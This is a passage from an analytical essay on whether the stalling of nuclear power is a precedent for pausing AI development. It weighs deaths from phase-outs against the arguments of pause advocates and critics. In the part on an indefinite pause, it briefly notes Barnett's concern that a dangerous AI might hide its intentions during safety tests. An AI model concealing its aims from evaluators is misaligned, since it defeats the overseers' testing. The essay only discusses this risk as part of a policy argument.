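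Jarvis and colleagues found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. Most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, and wholesale electricity prices also rose. They conclude that politicians would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out was worth it.

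AI Impacts and others often quote 1,100 additional deaths a year for Germany. This figure comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's 2019 working paper, which had the same title as the published version and estimated a total cost of about $12 billion a year. The published cost range is lower, so the older death count may also be too high.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives a larger estimate of 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. That is about 1,600 deaths a year since 2011, so even an advocate's estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the working paper's.

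Despite these costs, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people notice the danger of a nuclear accident but can't easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant.

### Expensive electricity in Japan

Japan's shutdown after Fukushima caused deaths in another way. Utilities bought more fossil fuel to replace their reactors, electricity became more expensive, and people used less of it to heat their homes. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) studied how this affected deaths in cold weather.

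The researchers could separate the effect of price from other changes because each Japanese region had one electricity company, and some companies had relied far more on reactors than others. Before the accident, reactors supplied 44 percent of the electricity in Hokkaido but only 3 percent in Chugoku. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household prices rose by 33 percent in Hokkaido and 15 percent in Chugoku. The government had to approve price increases, so prices rose in sudden steps, at different times in different regions.

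Neidell and colleagues used monthly data from 21 large Japanese cities between 2007 and 2014. They found that a 10 percent increase in the price of electricity reduced household use by about 3 percent after two months. Cold weather raised the death rate more when electricity was expensive. They estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so they scaled this up to more than 4,500 deaths nationwide.

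The national figure assumes that people elsewhere responded to prices as people in the cities did. High oil prices also made electricity more expensive during these years, so some of the deaths might have happened even if the reactors had stayed open. But the estimate counts only deaths from cold, not those from burning more fossil fuel.

Neidell and colleagues compare the 4,500 deaths from the shutdown with a projected 130 deaths from Fukushima's radiation. This comparison understates the accident's toll. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships of the disaster and the evacuation, although some of those people might have died even without the nuclear accident. With those deaths included, the shutdown still appears to have killed more people than the accident, but about twice as many rather than thirty-five times as many.

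### Deaths that working reactors prevented

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, along with 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. By the 2000s reactors were preventing about 76,000 deaths a year, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000.

The calculation assumes that fossil fuels would have supplied all the missing electricity. Coal replaces each reactor that ran at more than 65 percent of its capacity and gas replaces the others, so coal makes up about 95 percent of the replacement. Kharecha and Hansen justify the large share of coal by saying that coal plants resembled nuclear plants in size, cost and how steadily they ran. If gas had replaced all the reactors, there would have been about a tenth as many deaths.

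A group of critics led by Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, disputed the study. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* that they had not treated nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels, and that they had reported average death rates with ranges rather than picking the highest rates for coal. For most of the period they studied, wind and solar produced too little power to replace a country's reactors, so it was reasonable to assume that fossil fuels would have replaced them.

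Their total measures the benefit of reactors that companies built, though it is sometimes taken as the harm done by the stall. It is relevant to the stall only as a basis for estimating how many deaths each additional reactor might have prevented. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 92 percent of the time produces about 8 TWh a year. If it replaced coal, it would prevent about 200 deaths a year at the rate AI Impacts uses.

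### Estimates that assume many more reactors

The largest estimates come from extending the nuclear boom of the 1960s and 1970s into later decades. Lang assumes that reactors kept getting cheaper and spreading at their early rates. Nuclear power would then cost about a tenth of what it does, and it could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. These totals therefore depend heavily on disputed cost data for early reactors.

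Korzekwa makes a milder version of the argument, that building fewer reactors gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. The stall may have done this harm. But France built dozens of reactors and its costs rose anyway, so more construction would not necessarily have made American reactors cheaper.

Poberejsky and Gex estimate that without the Three Mile Island accident the United States could have avoided 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million deaths. In their scenario, reactors would be about three times as powerful as today's and would supply 94 percent of American electricity. They infer the extra power from a link between nuclear physics patents and reactor size. By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* estimates that the whole world could have avoided 28.9 billion tonnes since 1991, about half of Poberejsky and Gex's figure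 for the United States alone.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in nuclear construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they found that the world would have had 389 more plants if construction had continued on its earlier trend, and that each would have saved more than 800,000 years of life.

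That seems far too high. At 200 deaths a year, a one-gigawatt reactor replacing coal would prevent 7,600 deaths in 38 years. If each death took ten years of life, that would be 76,000 years, less than a tenth of the figure for each plant. A plant with two reactors would still fall far short. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their total literally, and they do not weigh it against the expected harm from accidents.

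A more cautious counterfactual is that utilities finished the 32 American reactors they abandoned during construction between 1980 and 1984. If each had a capacity of one gigawatt and ran 80 percent of the time, the reactors would have produced about 224 TWh a year. If that electricity had replaced coal power, it would have prevented about 5,600 deaths and 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or about 140,000 deaths and 4.5 billion tonnes over 25 years.

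Even 140,000 is too high an estimate of the deaths caused by protest, because utilities gave up many of these plants for lack of money or customers. The estimate is also based on the European death rate for coal, and the American rate may be lower. But if the anti-nuclear movement was responsible for only a tenth of those deaths, that would still be 14,000.

### Accidents, waste and weapons

A country with fewer reactors also has fewer chances of a serious accident like Chernobyl. According to Kharecha and Hansen, a United Nations scientific committee could conclusively attribute 43 deaths to Chernobyl's radiation by 2006. *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018) reports forecasts of 4,000 deaths from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, and 93,000 from Greenpeace. The forecasts include cancers that doctors cannot trace to the accident in any individual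 patient. Even the Greenpeace figure is only slightly higher than Kharecha and Hansen's average estimate of the deaths that reactors prevented each year in the 2000s.

A count of deaths per terawatt-hour leaves out some of the harm from nuclear accidents. Scientific American describes a survey of Ukrainians 20 years after Chernobyl, in which people who had received even a small extra dose of radiation tended to be less satisfied with their lives. Evacuees also lost homes and farms.

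The financial cost of accidents could substantially reduce the savings from nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues put the emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl at $68 billion, and *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* suggests that the full cost could be hundreds of billions. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 TWh, so if Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost $1 trillion, that would be $10 for every MWh, or half the saving that AI Impacts assumes. The $10 figure may be too high for American plants, which do not use Chernobyl's reactor design.

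Weibezahn and colleagues point out that international agreements limit an operator's liability for such accidents, which leaves the public to cover the rest of the cost. Comparisons based on the price of electricity therefore make nuclear power look cheaper than it is, just as they do for coal when they leave out air pollution.

Waste is harder to price. Reactors produce a small volume of it, but many countries have still not decided how to dispose of it. The United States never completed its planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, while Finland chose a site around 2000. More American reactors would have produced more waste, but the country already needed somewhere to put what it had.

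Nobody has a good way to estimate the harm from the spread of nuclear weapons, and Kharecha and Hansen leave it out for that reason. More reactors in the United States would have done little to spread weapons directly, since the country already had them. But a worldwide boom would have given more governments nuclear expertise and materials. If that made a nuclear war even slightly more likely, the expected deaths could exceed the lives saved by cleaner air.

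### Would the money have been well spent?

Building every planned reactor could have wasted a lot of money, because by the late 1970s utilities already had more capacity than they needed. Poberejsky and Gex mention the Washington Public Power Supply System, which tried to build five reactors on three sites with three different designs. This led to one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. In 2017, two South Carolina utilities abandoned two reactors of the same type as Vogtle's after spending heavily on them.

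Opponents deserve some credit where they stopped a bad project early, because that saved money. But they usually worked by delaying projects, which could also waste money, as it did at Shoreham.

The case for spending money on new reactors has weakened as renewables have become cheaper. Weibezahn and colleagues report that Lazard's 2025 estimates were $38 to $78 per MWh for large solar plants, $37 to $86 for onshore wind, and at least $141 for new nuclear power. The solar figures don't include the cost of backup at night, so the researchers also modelled whole electricity systems. The cheapest systems used mostly renewables, with storage and customers who could shift their demand, and new reactors played only a small part.

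Two of the researchers, Mark Jacobson and Christian Breyer, have long argued that the world can run entirely on renewable energy. Other models give reactors a larger role when they assume lower construction costs, cheaper financing or less room for renewables. The disagreement is partly about whether builders can repeat South Korea's reported costs. The $20 saving in AI Impacts' estimate also depends on this.

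The stall may even have helped renewables become cheap. Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, which passed the law to phase out reactors, also introduced generous payments for solar power in 2000. German demand helped manufacturers expand and cut their prices worldwide. Without its opposition to nuclear power, Germany might have spent less on solar panels, though it could also have paid for both reactors and solar power.

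Wind and solar power became cheap too late to replace the coal that countries burned in the 1980s and 1990s. A reactor that opened in 1985 could have prevented deaths for 25 years before solar power became a serious competitor on price. Wind and solar are already cheaper than a reactor ordered today, which may not open until the late 2030s.

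## How do pause advocates use the precedent as encouragement?

Pause advocates often hear that nobody can stop AI, because it is so useful and so many powerful people want it. They point to nuclear power as a technology that people have stopped before. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nuclear power was a valuable technology.
2. Governments, utilities and manufacturers wanted to build much more of it.
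3. In several countries, regulators, courts, parliaments and voters stopped its growth, using powers they already had.
4. Those countries carried on much as before, without economic collapse or dictatorship.
5. Powerful support therefore doesn't make a valuable technology inevitable, and ordinary institutions might be able to halt frontier AI too.

The third step is weaker for the United States than for some other countries. By 1975 American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors because demand for electricity had slowed, so the owners of many of the plants that opponents fought were losing interest anyway. Austria, Italy and Germany are better examples, since voters or governments there gave up plants that companies had already built.

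### An observer in 1978

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (Heninger, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. A person who heard in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have expected something terrible to happen first, such as a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. They might even have expected a world government. In 1961 the philosopher Bertrand Russell had called for an international authority strong enough to keep nuclear weapons out of every nation's hands.

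In Heninger's account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules until new plants cost too much to build, while other industries kept the economy growing. Heninger accepts that the economy probably grew more slowly than it would have with more reactors.

Heninger admits in a footnote that the dates exaggerate the halt, because utilities finished dozens of reactors between them. But the observer would have been almost as surprised to hear the accurate version, that companies would start and finish only two more reactors in the next 45 years.

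Heninger thinks many people now make the observer's mistake about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that the choice was between making AGI go well and waiting for an asteroid to hit. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but he thought that without AI there was a more than 50 percent chance that engineered diseases, stagnation or tyranny would leave people dead or in steep decline within a century. On those estimates a permanent ban looks worse than AI, although Alexander thought short, well-designed pauses could help a lot.

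Heninger agrees that these dangers are real but thinks 50 percent is far too high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the existential risk from engineered diseases over the next century at about 1 in 30.

A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* explained why such predictions can mislead. If you learned only that nobody had built AGI by 2100, you might reasonably suspect that a disaster had stopped them, but that doesn't mean a decision to stop would cause a disaster. The observer in 1978 would have confused these two claims.

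Another reader thought that even an uneventful fifty-year ban could be terrible, because most of the people they love would die of old age before advanced AI could help them. The nuclear precedent doesn't resolve this objection. The countries that stopped building reactors survived, but coal smoke killed some people who would otherwise have lived.

### Would a long pause need a police state?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, and Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, fear that enforcing a long pause would require a dangerous concentration of power. Researchers could move to countries with looser rules, and better algorithms would reduce the hardware a project needs. If that requirement halved every year, a system that needs 100,000 specialised chips today would need about 100 after ten years. Governments could then no longer find every project by watching large data centres, and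 might have to monitor ordinary computers worldwide.

Heninger replies that a pause would slow progress on algorithms too, because money and talented people would leave the field. Only a few companies can do some of the work needed to make advanced chips, so governments would have few places to watch. The United States also prosecutes people who move abroad, as it did Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had moved himself and his business to the Bahamas.

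Nuclear history can't settle this disagreement, because power reactors never became small or cheap enough for people to build in secret. Another reader pointed out that Heninger lists bans that worked and leaves out ones that failed, such as those on alcohol, recreational drugs and pirated music, all of which people can make or copy cheaply with little risk of being caught. If training a dangerous AI system becomes that easy, Prohibition will be a better guide than the nuclear case.

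Heninger and Barnett disagree less than it first appears, partly because they have different lengths of time in mind. Most of Heninger's examples lasted about 50 years, and Barnett accepts that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might hold back AI for that long, but he thinks a 1,000-year pause would require something more drastic. Heninger doubts that even a police state would last 1,000 years, since any institution survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it.

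### From some countries to the whole world

Several countries stopped nuclear power, but others, such as China, kept building reactors. This was no great problem for German opponents who wanted to close German plants, but for someone who fears that a single AI system could kill everyone, a halt in only some countries might achieve very little.

Heninger argues that inventing a technology is harder than copying it. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, the work usually doesn't move abroad. American rules applied only to American plants, yet Heninger believes they held back reactor research worldwide. Countries that still build reactors mostly use types developed before 1970.

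Heninger's own examples suggest a long delay rather than a permanent stop. China's experimental molten salt reactor follows the design of one that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 1965 to 1969. China's pebble-bed reactor, which began producing power in 2021, is based on a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988. In both cases, China took up work that another country had abandoned decades before. Old designs may also have survived because they worked well enough, so their age is weak evidence that American regulation stopped better ones.

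Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, is more optimistic about countries stopping together. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, but doesn't discuss it further. Her argument relies on the number of examples, which also include human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. She notes that countries with quite different cultures have often become cautious about the same things. Few have pursued human cloning, for instance, although they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

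Grace also questions whether countries must race to build AI. In her simplest game, two players each choose whether to build. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes all ten of the other's units. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players have. The table shows one player's average result. If neither builds, both get zero.

| Chance that building destroys everything | You alone build | Both build | Only the other builds |
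|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

If there is no risk of disaster, building is the best choice regardless of what the other player does. If the risk is 50 percent, the best choice is to do the same as the other player. With these payoffs, once the risk is above 45 percent, it is best to hold back if the other player does. Above 90 percent, it is best to hold back regardless of what the other player does. Grace made up the payoffs, and the first threshold would be much lower if extinction counted for more than ten units.

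The game shows that two frightened countries might both prefer to stop, but only if they agreed that the danger was high. Nuclear power offers little evidence about whether rivals can do this. When Germany closed its reactors, it gave up a source of electricity, but it had no reason to fear that France would use its reactors to dominate it. Human cloning is a better precedent for a worldwide halt, though governments probably wanted cloning much less than they want AI.

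AI can also repay its developers sooner than nuclear power can. Another reader of Heninger's essay observed that a reactor takes six to eight years to build and longer to break even, while a company can train and sell an AI system within a year. This makes AI harder for politicians to give up. A 2023 reply argued that governments did not yet see AI as decisive, because a British strategy document mentioned AI 15 times and "nuclear" 43 times. That evidence is out of date, since da Rui and Fournes wrote in 2026 that Beijing was reportedly preparing a $295 billion plan for a network of data centres.

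### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, thinks that restraint of this kind has never worked for technologies like AI. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he treats AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning it leads to many other inventions and spreads through the whole economy. He counts 24 earlier ones, from fire to the internet, and according to Air University's review of the book, he claims that all of them spread across the globe. In the chapter that Rowe (2025) reproduces in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, he adds that inventors can neither predict nor control how others use their inventions.

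Suleyman acknowledges that some societies resisted for a time. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press of its own until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out most foreign influence for more than two centuries. But he argues that both eventually gave in.

Nuclear power does not disprove this claim, because it is one way of making electricity, not a general-purpose technology. A country without reactors can still make electricity from coal, but one that gave up AI might have no comparable substitute.

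Suleyman's count has its own weakness, though, because people call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread through the economy. A promising technology that a society stopped early would not be on the list, because nobody would know how widely it might have spread. The record of 24 out of 24 is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

Delays also matter more to pause advocates than Suleyman acknowledges. If researchers can learn to make AI safe within 20 years, a pause of that length could be enough, even if the technology spreads everywhere afterwards.

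Suleyman has since promised a limited form of restraint. In December 2025 he said that Microsoft would stop developing AI that began to threaten humanity, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* quotes him as ruling out work on any system that could "run away from us". This promise doesn't contradict his book, because one company can keep it while its competitors carry on.

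### How much did protest change the odds?

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in several AI protests, set out in 2023 to answer Suleyman. Harrison thought general-purpose technologies were the wrong comparison. Individual tinkerers developed many of them, while a few very large companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison looked instead for technologies driven by similar commercial or political forces and opposed by people with similar fears. Each case also had to involve protest, which Harrison defined broadly enough to include open letters.

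This produced six case studies: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, and CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For each outcome, Harrison estimated how much protest raised or lowered its probability. The table gives some of these estimates in percentage points.

| Outcome | How much protest raised its probability |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts stronger climate policies, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
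| Harvard researchers drop a geoengineering test in Sweden | 30 to 60 |
| Europe stops approving new GM crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5 to 15 |

Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is different from causing 10 to 30 percent of the phase-out. If the probability without protest was 50 percent, for example, protest would have raised it to between 60 and 80 percent.

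To measure protest's effect, Harrison first subtracted the probability of the event without protest from 100 percent. A reader objected that this gave protest too much credit, because an event isn't certain in advance just because it later happened. Harrison changed the definition. Another reader thought "5–15%" meant two probabilities, with and without protest, and Harrison explained that it was a range for the difference between them.

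The figures are personal judgements. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and asked experts to point out mistakes. The nuclear section contains at least one, where Harrison writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power. Italy ran four plants and later closed them. The German estimate also depends on how much of the movement one imagines removing. Angela Merkel's government might well have acted without the 2011 demonstrations. But without the whole movement since the 1970s, she might have had no Green party to worry about, and the effect of protest could be much larger than 30 points.

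Harrison also chose cases in which protest might have worked. These cases can show that protest sometimes helps, but not how often it fails. Harrison agreed with a reader who raised the opposite problem, that people may overlook successful protests because the technologies they stopped look doomed in hindsight.

Readers' main objection was that AI has much stronger backing. One argued that none of the other industries would have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments considered none of those technologies uniquely important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that the German stakes were high too. Energy companies stood to gain about €73 billion in extra profits from a 2010 law extending the lives of reactors, and the government reversed it a year later. Harrison accepted that AI matters more strategically.

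Another reader noted that people had used most of these technologies before rejecting them, whereas the first use of a sufficiently powerful AI might be fatal. Harrison agreed that a halt would have to come before that first use, and considered geoengineering closer to AI in this respect. But the geoengineering tests that protesters stopped were small university projects with no large industry behind them, so far less money was at stake than with AI.

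### PauseAI's argument for a constituency

Da Rui and Fournes explain how PauseAI hopes to overcome that kind of backing. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, told the group in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think many politicians are in her position. In their view, acting would mean fighting a rich industry, and politicians suffer more for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with everyone else. They think acting becomes safer for politicians if enough voters say they care about existential risk and will remember it at an election.

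They list five conditions for a pause:

- Voters must visibly support it.
- Enough influential people must agree that it is the responsible choice.
- Several major governments must want it enough to make staying out unattractive.
- Experts must have a workable treaty and means of enforcing it ready.
- Somebody must be able to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI works mainly on the first, third and fifth. Da Rui and Fournes expect the event to create only a brief opportunity, so the movement has to exist beforehand.

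Pause advocates take the idea of a sudden surge in participation from Mark and Paul Engler's *This Is an Uprising*. Their view that politicians respond to movements that look worthy, united, numerous and committed comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly. They take the idea that a movement needs people in four roles, from respectable citizens to rebels, from the American activist Bill Moyer. They do not base any of these ideas on nuclear power.

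But Moyer's theory came out of the anti-nuclear movement. In *The Movement Action Plan*, Moyer (1987) recalls meeting 45 organisers from the Clamshell Alliance in February 1978. They had won national attention by occupying the Seabrook site the year before, yet they arrived depressed because construction was continuing. To persuade them that they were winning, Moyer stayed up most of the night writing a model of the stages that successful movements pass through. *Doing Democracy*, the later book by Moyer, Finley and colleagues that da Rui and Fournes cite, also has a chapter on the anti-nuclear movement.

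Moyer is more confident than his evidence warrants. He says the American movement took off in 1977 and treats the lack of new orders and the cancelled reactors as signs of its success. But his own figures show that utilities ordered only six reactors and cancelled more than 20 in 1975 and 1976. Most of the fall in orders came before the take-off, so the take-off can't have caused it.

The best evidence from the anti-nuclear movement for PauseAI's argument comes from West Germany, where larger parties began to compete for anti-nuclear voters after an environmental list helped push the Free Democrats out of Lower Saxony's parliament in 1978. But an organised constituency was not always necessary, since Denmark's prime minister backed away from reactors in 1976 after reading opinion polls.

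A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, offered a recent counterexample to PauseAI. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, without any visible public campaign for what the commenter called the "Fable ban". Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but replied that another leader can reverse such a decision just as quickly. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. That supports Fournes's point, though a ban of less than three weeks is weak evidence of how long a deliberate pause would last.

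### Does the movement have to come before the warning shot?

The American anti-nuclear movement was well organised before the Three Mile Island accident. A Clamshell Alliance member writing for Waging Nonviolence (2024) recalls that a permitted rally at Seabrook drew about 18,000 people in 1978, and credits the accident a year later with taking their message "to the next level". Tom Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says in the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017) that Seabrook made people across the country aware of the issue.

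Preparation helped opponents at Shoreham use the accident by taking advantage of the new rules on emergency planning. But preparation did not save the Clamshell Alliance's campaign against Seabrook. According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, Seabrook received its operating permit soon after George H. W. Bush, whom New Hampshire's pro-nuclear governor supported, won the 1988 presidential election.

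Germany after Fukushima fits PauseAI's argument better. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had existed for more than 35 years, and the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections within weeks of the accident. An earlier government had already passed a phase-out law, so ministers knew what to do. France did not phase out nuclear power after the accident, and its movement had never recovered from its defeats in the 1970s. But France also depended on reactors for most of its electricity, which may explain the difference just as well.

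But a movement can be ready when an accident happens and still have too few allies in power to win. When Chernobyl exploded in 1986, West Germany's anti-nuclear movement was already large and the Greens had seats in the federal parliament, but the country kept its reactors. A phase-out law came only after the Greens joined the government in 1998.

Austria's 1978 vote showed that a halt does not always require an accident. Harrison found that European opponents of GM crops succeeded without a GM disaster, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep and an outbreak of mad cow disease had made people uneasy about food and biotechnology. These opponents had been organising since the 1980s.

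The German movement took more than two decades to win its first phase-out law, and PauseAI may not have that much time. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that with ten times the money, PauseAI could build a large, effective movement in under two years. Germany could also close its reactors without waiting for other countries, and after Fukushima it set a date for doing so while China kept building new ones. PauseAI's treaty needs several major powers to act together.

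## Why do others read the precedent as a warning?

People who read the nuclear case as a warning usually agree that a popular coalition could halt AI, but they worry about the consequences. Some of them sell AI or invest in it. Others fear AI themselves, and many of them took part in a September 2023 online debate about pausing it. They worried that a pause would last too long, that campaigning would turn people against useful safety research, that a world without new AI would have its own dangers, and that regulators would be too cautious.

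### A temporary pause could become a long one

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. In 1974, for example, scientists agreed to stop some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and they soon resumed. Bans on human cloning have lasted. Barnett sees three ways that AI could end up under a lasting ban, and two of his examples come from nuclear power:

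- Governments could openly ban advanced AI for an indefinite time, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could announce a temporary pause and then extend it. After Fukushima, Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every reactor.
- They could keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody can build it. Barnett compares this to the United States, where nuclear capacity has been flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

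Barnett put the chance of such restrictions on AI at between 10 and 50 percent. He counts only restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. The restrictions must also have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not be permanent. By advanced AI he means systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

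The estimate is a personal judgement, and it isn't the probability of a bad outcome. Someone who thinks researchers need 20 years to make AI safe would welcome some of the restrictions Barnett counts.

He gives several reasons to expect a temporary pause to grow. If companies had to prove a new system was safe, he doubts they could do it in six months. He thinks it might take decades or even centuries, because a dangerous AI might hide its intentions during tests. Other groups might also want to keep the ban for their own reasons, such as protecting jobs.

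Better hardware would also make a pause harder to lift. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, so after a ten-year pause the same budget would buy 10 to 32 times as much computing power. Companies could then train far more capable models almost at once. Politicians who expected this jump might extend the pause, which would make the jump larger.

The German example is weaker than it looks. Angela Merkel's ministers used the three months to return to a phase-out that they had weakened the year before, and parliament then voted for it. In the United States, capacity stopped growing largely because orders for new reactors had collapsed in the mid-1970s. Still, other countries show that a halt can last for decades. Belgium kept its phase-out law for 22 years, and Italians voted against nuclear power almost 40 years ago.

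Several readers replied that a pause doesn't have to be indefinite to be useful. Barnett largely agreed, saying he was quite uncertain about short pauses and objected mainly to campaigning for an indefinite one. Another reader wanted strict rules on dangerous systems to last indefinitely, with exceptions for kinds of AI that experts found safe. Under that proposal, a long-lasting rule would be what campaigners had asked for, and Barnett's estimate would partly measure their success.

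Barnett prefers other policies, such as compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems. But American reactors also needed licences, and he blames their regulators for part of the stall. Licensing AI could lead to the third outcome on his list if regulators kept raising the standard.

### Campaigning could drive away the people who make AI safer

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried in 2023 about how pause campaigns would change the people who work on AI safety. He described two futures and admitted that he had exaggerated both.

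He hoped the best young researchers would go into AI safety to learn how the newest models behaved, by building demonstrations and trying out ideas. Then, when the public demanded regulation, regulators could hire many capable people who understood the risks.

In the other future, AI safety would come to resemble environmentalism. It would reach more people but drive away many of those who understood the technology. Ngo said that someone had already called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler". Campaigners would exaggerate the dangers of existing models to win support, and the resulting rules would be messy and full of gaps.

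Ngo also feared that safety campaigners would block useful safety research, just as environmentalists have often opposed nuclear power even though it could help with climate change. He named three kinds of research at risk: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model; adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make it misbehave; and work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Nobody would set out to stop this work, but researchers might find it very hard to get access to the models they need.

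Korzekwa describes a similar problem with geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Opponents of experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but researchers lack the evidence partly because opponents have stopped even small experiments. A badly designed AI pause could create the same problem by requiring companies to prove that a system is safe while preventing safety researchers from studying it.

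A reader of Ngo's comment accepted the danger but guessed that environmentalism took at least five years to go wrong. The reader expected AGI soon enough that a similar decline in AI safety would come too late to matter. The reader also disputed Ngo's view that people had turned to campaigning because they thought technical work was hopeless, arguing that many had come to expect AGI sooner, which left less time for that work to succeed.

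Nuclear history gives this guess some support. The Sierra Club took eight years to go from accepting a reactor at Diablo Canyon to opposing all new ones. But quarrels over tactics can develop much faster, as they did in the Clamshell Alliance after it occupied the Seabrook site in 1977. PauseAI and PauseAI US fell out over moral condemnation of AI workers about three years after PauseAI began.

Campaigning hasn't driven away everyone with technical knowledge, though. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act when Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. They included a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. These endorsements are the opposite of what Ngo feared, although a few endorsements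 don't show how most researchers feel.

### Standing still has its own dangers

Stopping a technology doesn't stop the rest of society from changing. Manheim's *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, which takes up an idea from the writer Lewis Anslow, uses the anti-nuclear movement as an example of people forgetting this. The movement didn't campaign for coal, but people still wanted economic growth and the electricity that went with it. Where the movement delayed reactors, utilities burned more coal, so its successes damaged the environment.

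Germany after 2011 fits this account well, since coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In the United States, slower growth in electricity demand did more than protest to end reactor orders, so the account fits less well there.

David Manheim, a policy researcher who has argued for a moratorium on dangerous AI, expects many of AI's current problems to continue if development stops. People could still spread disinformation with existing models, and companies would keep finding new uses for them. Artists, writers and office workers would still lose work, and without further progress there might be less extra wealth to support them.

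Manheim calls the choice a trade-off between two sets of risks and doesn't conclude that progress is safer. He accepts that people who understand both sets of risks might still want to shut AI development down.

A rough calculation shows how this trade-off differs from the nuclear one. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is an extremely optimistic assumption, a one-year pause would lead to 60 million deaths. But about 8.2 billion people are alive today, so reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. The pause would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.07 points.

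Counting future generations, which these figures leave out, would strengthen the case for a pause. The figures also don't measure whether a pause would reduce the risk, and it might increase the risk if less careful developers caught up. But on these figures, preventing even a small chance of extinction could justify a long delay. The coal example can't settle the question because, although coal smoke has probably killed far more people than reactor accidents, neither could wipe out humanity.

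At the other extreme, Barnett suggests that if a pause lasted for centuries, people might come to see a lack of progress as normal, and some other catastrophe could eventually destroy them. He doesn't find this very plausible, but it matters to anyone who supports a pause for the sake of future generations.

### Regulators take the blame for accidents but get little credit for benefits

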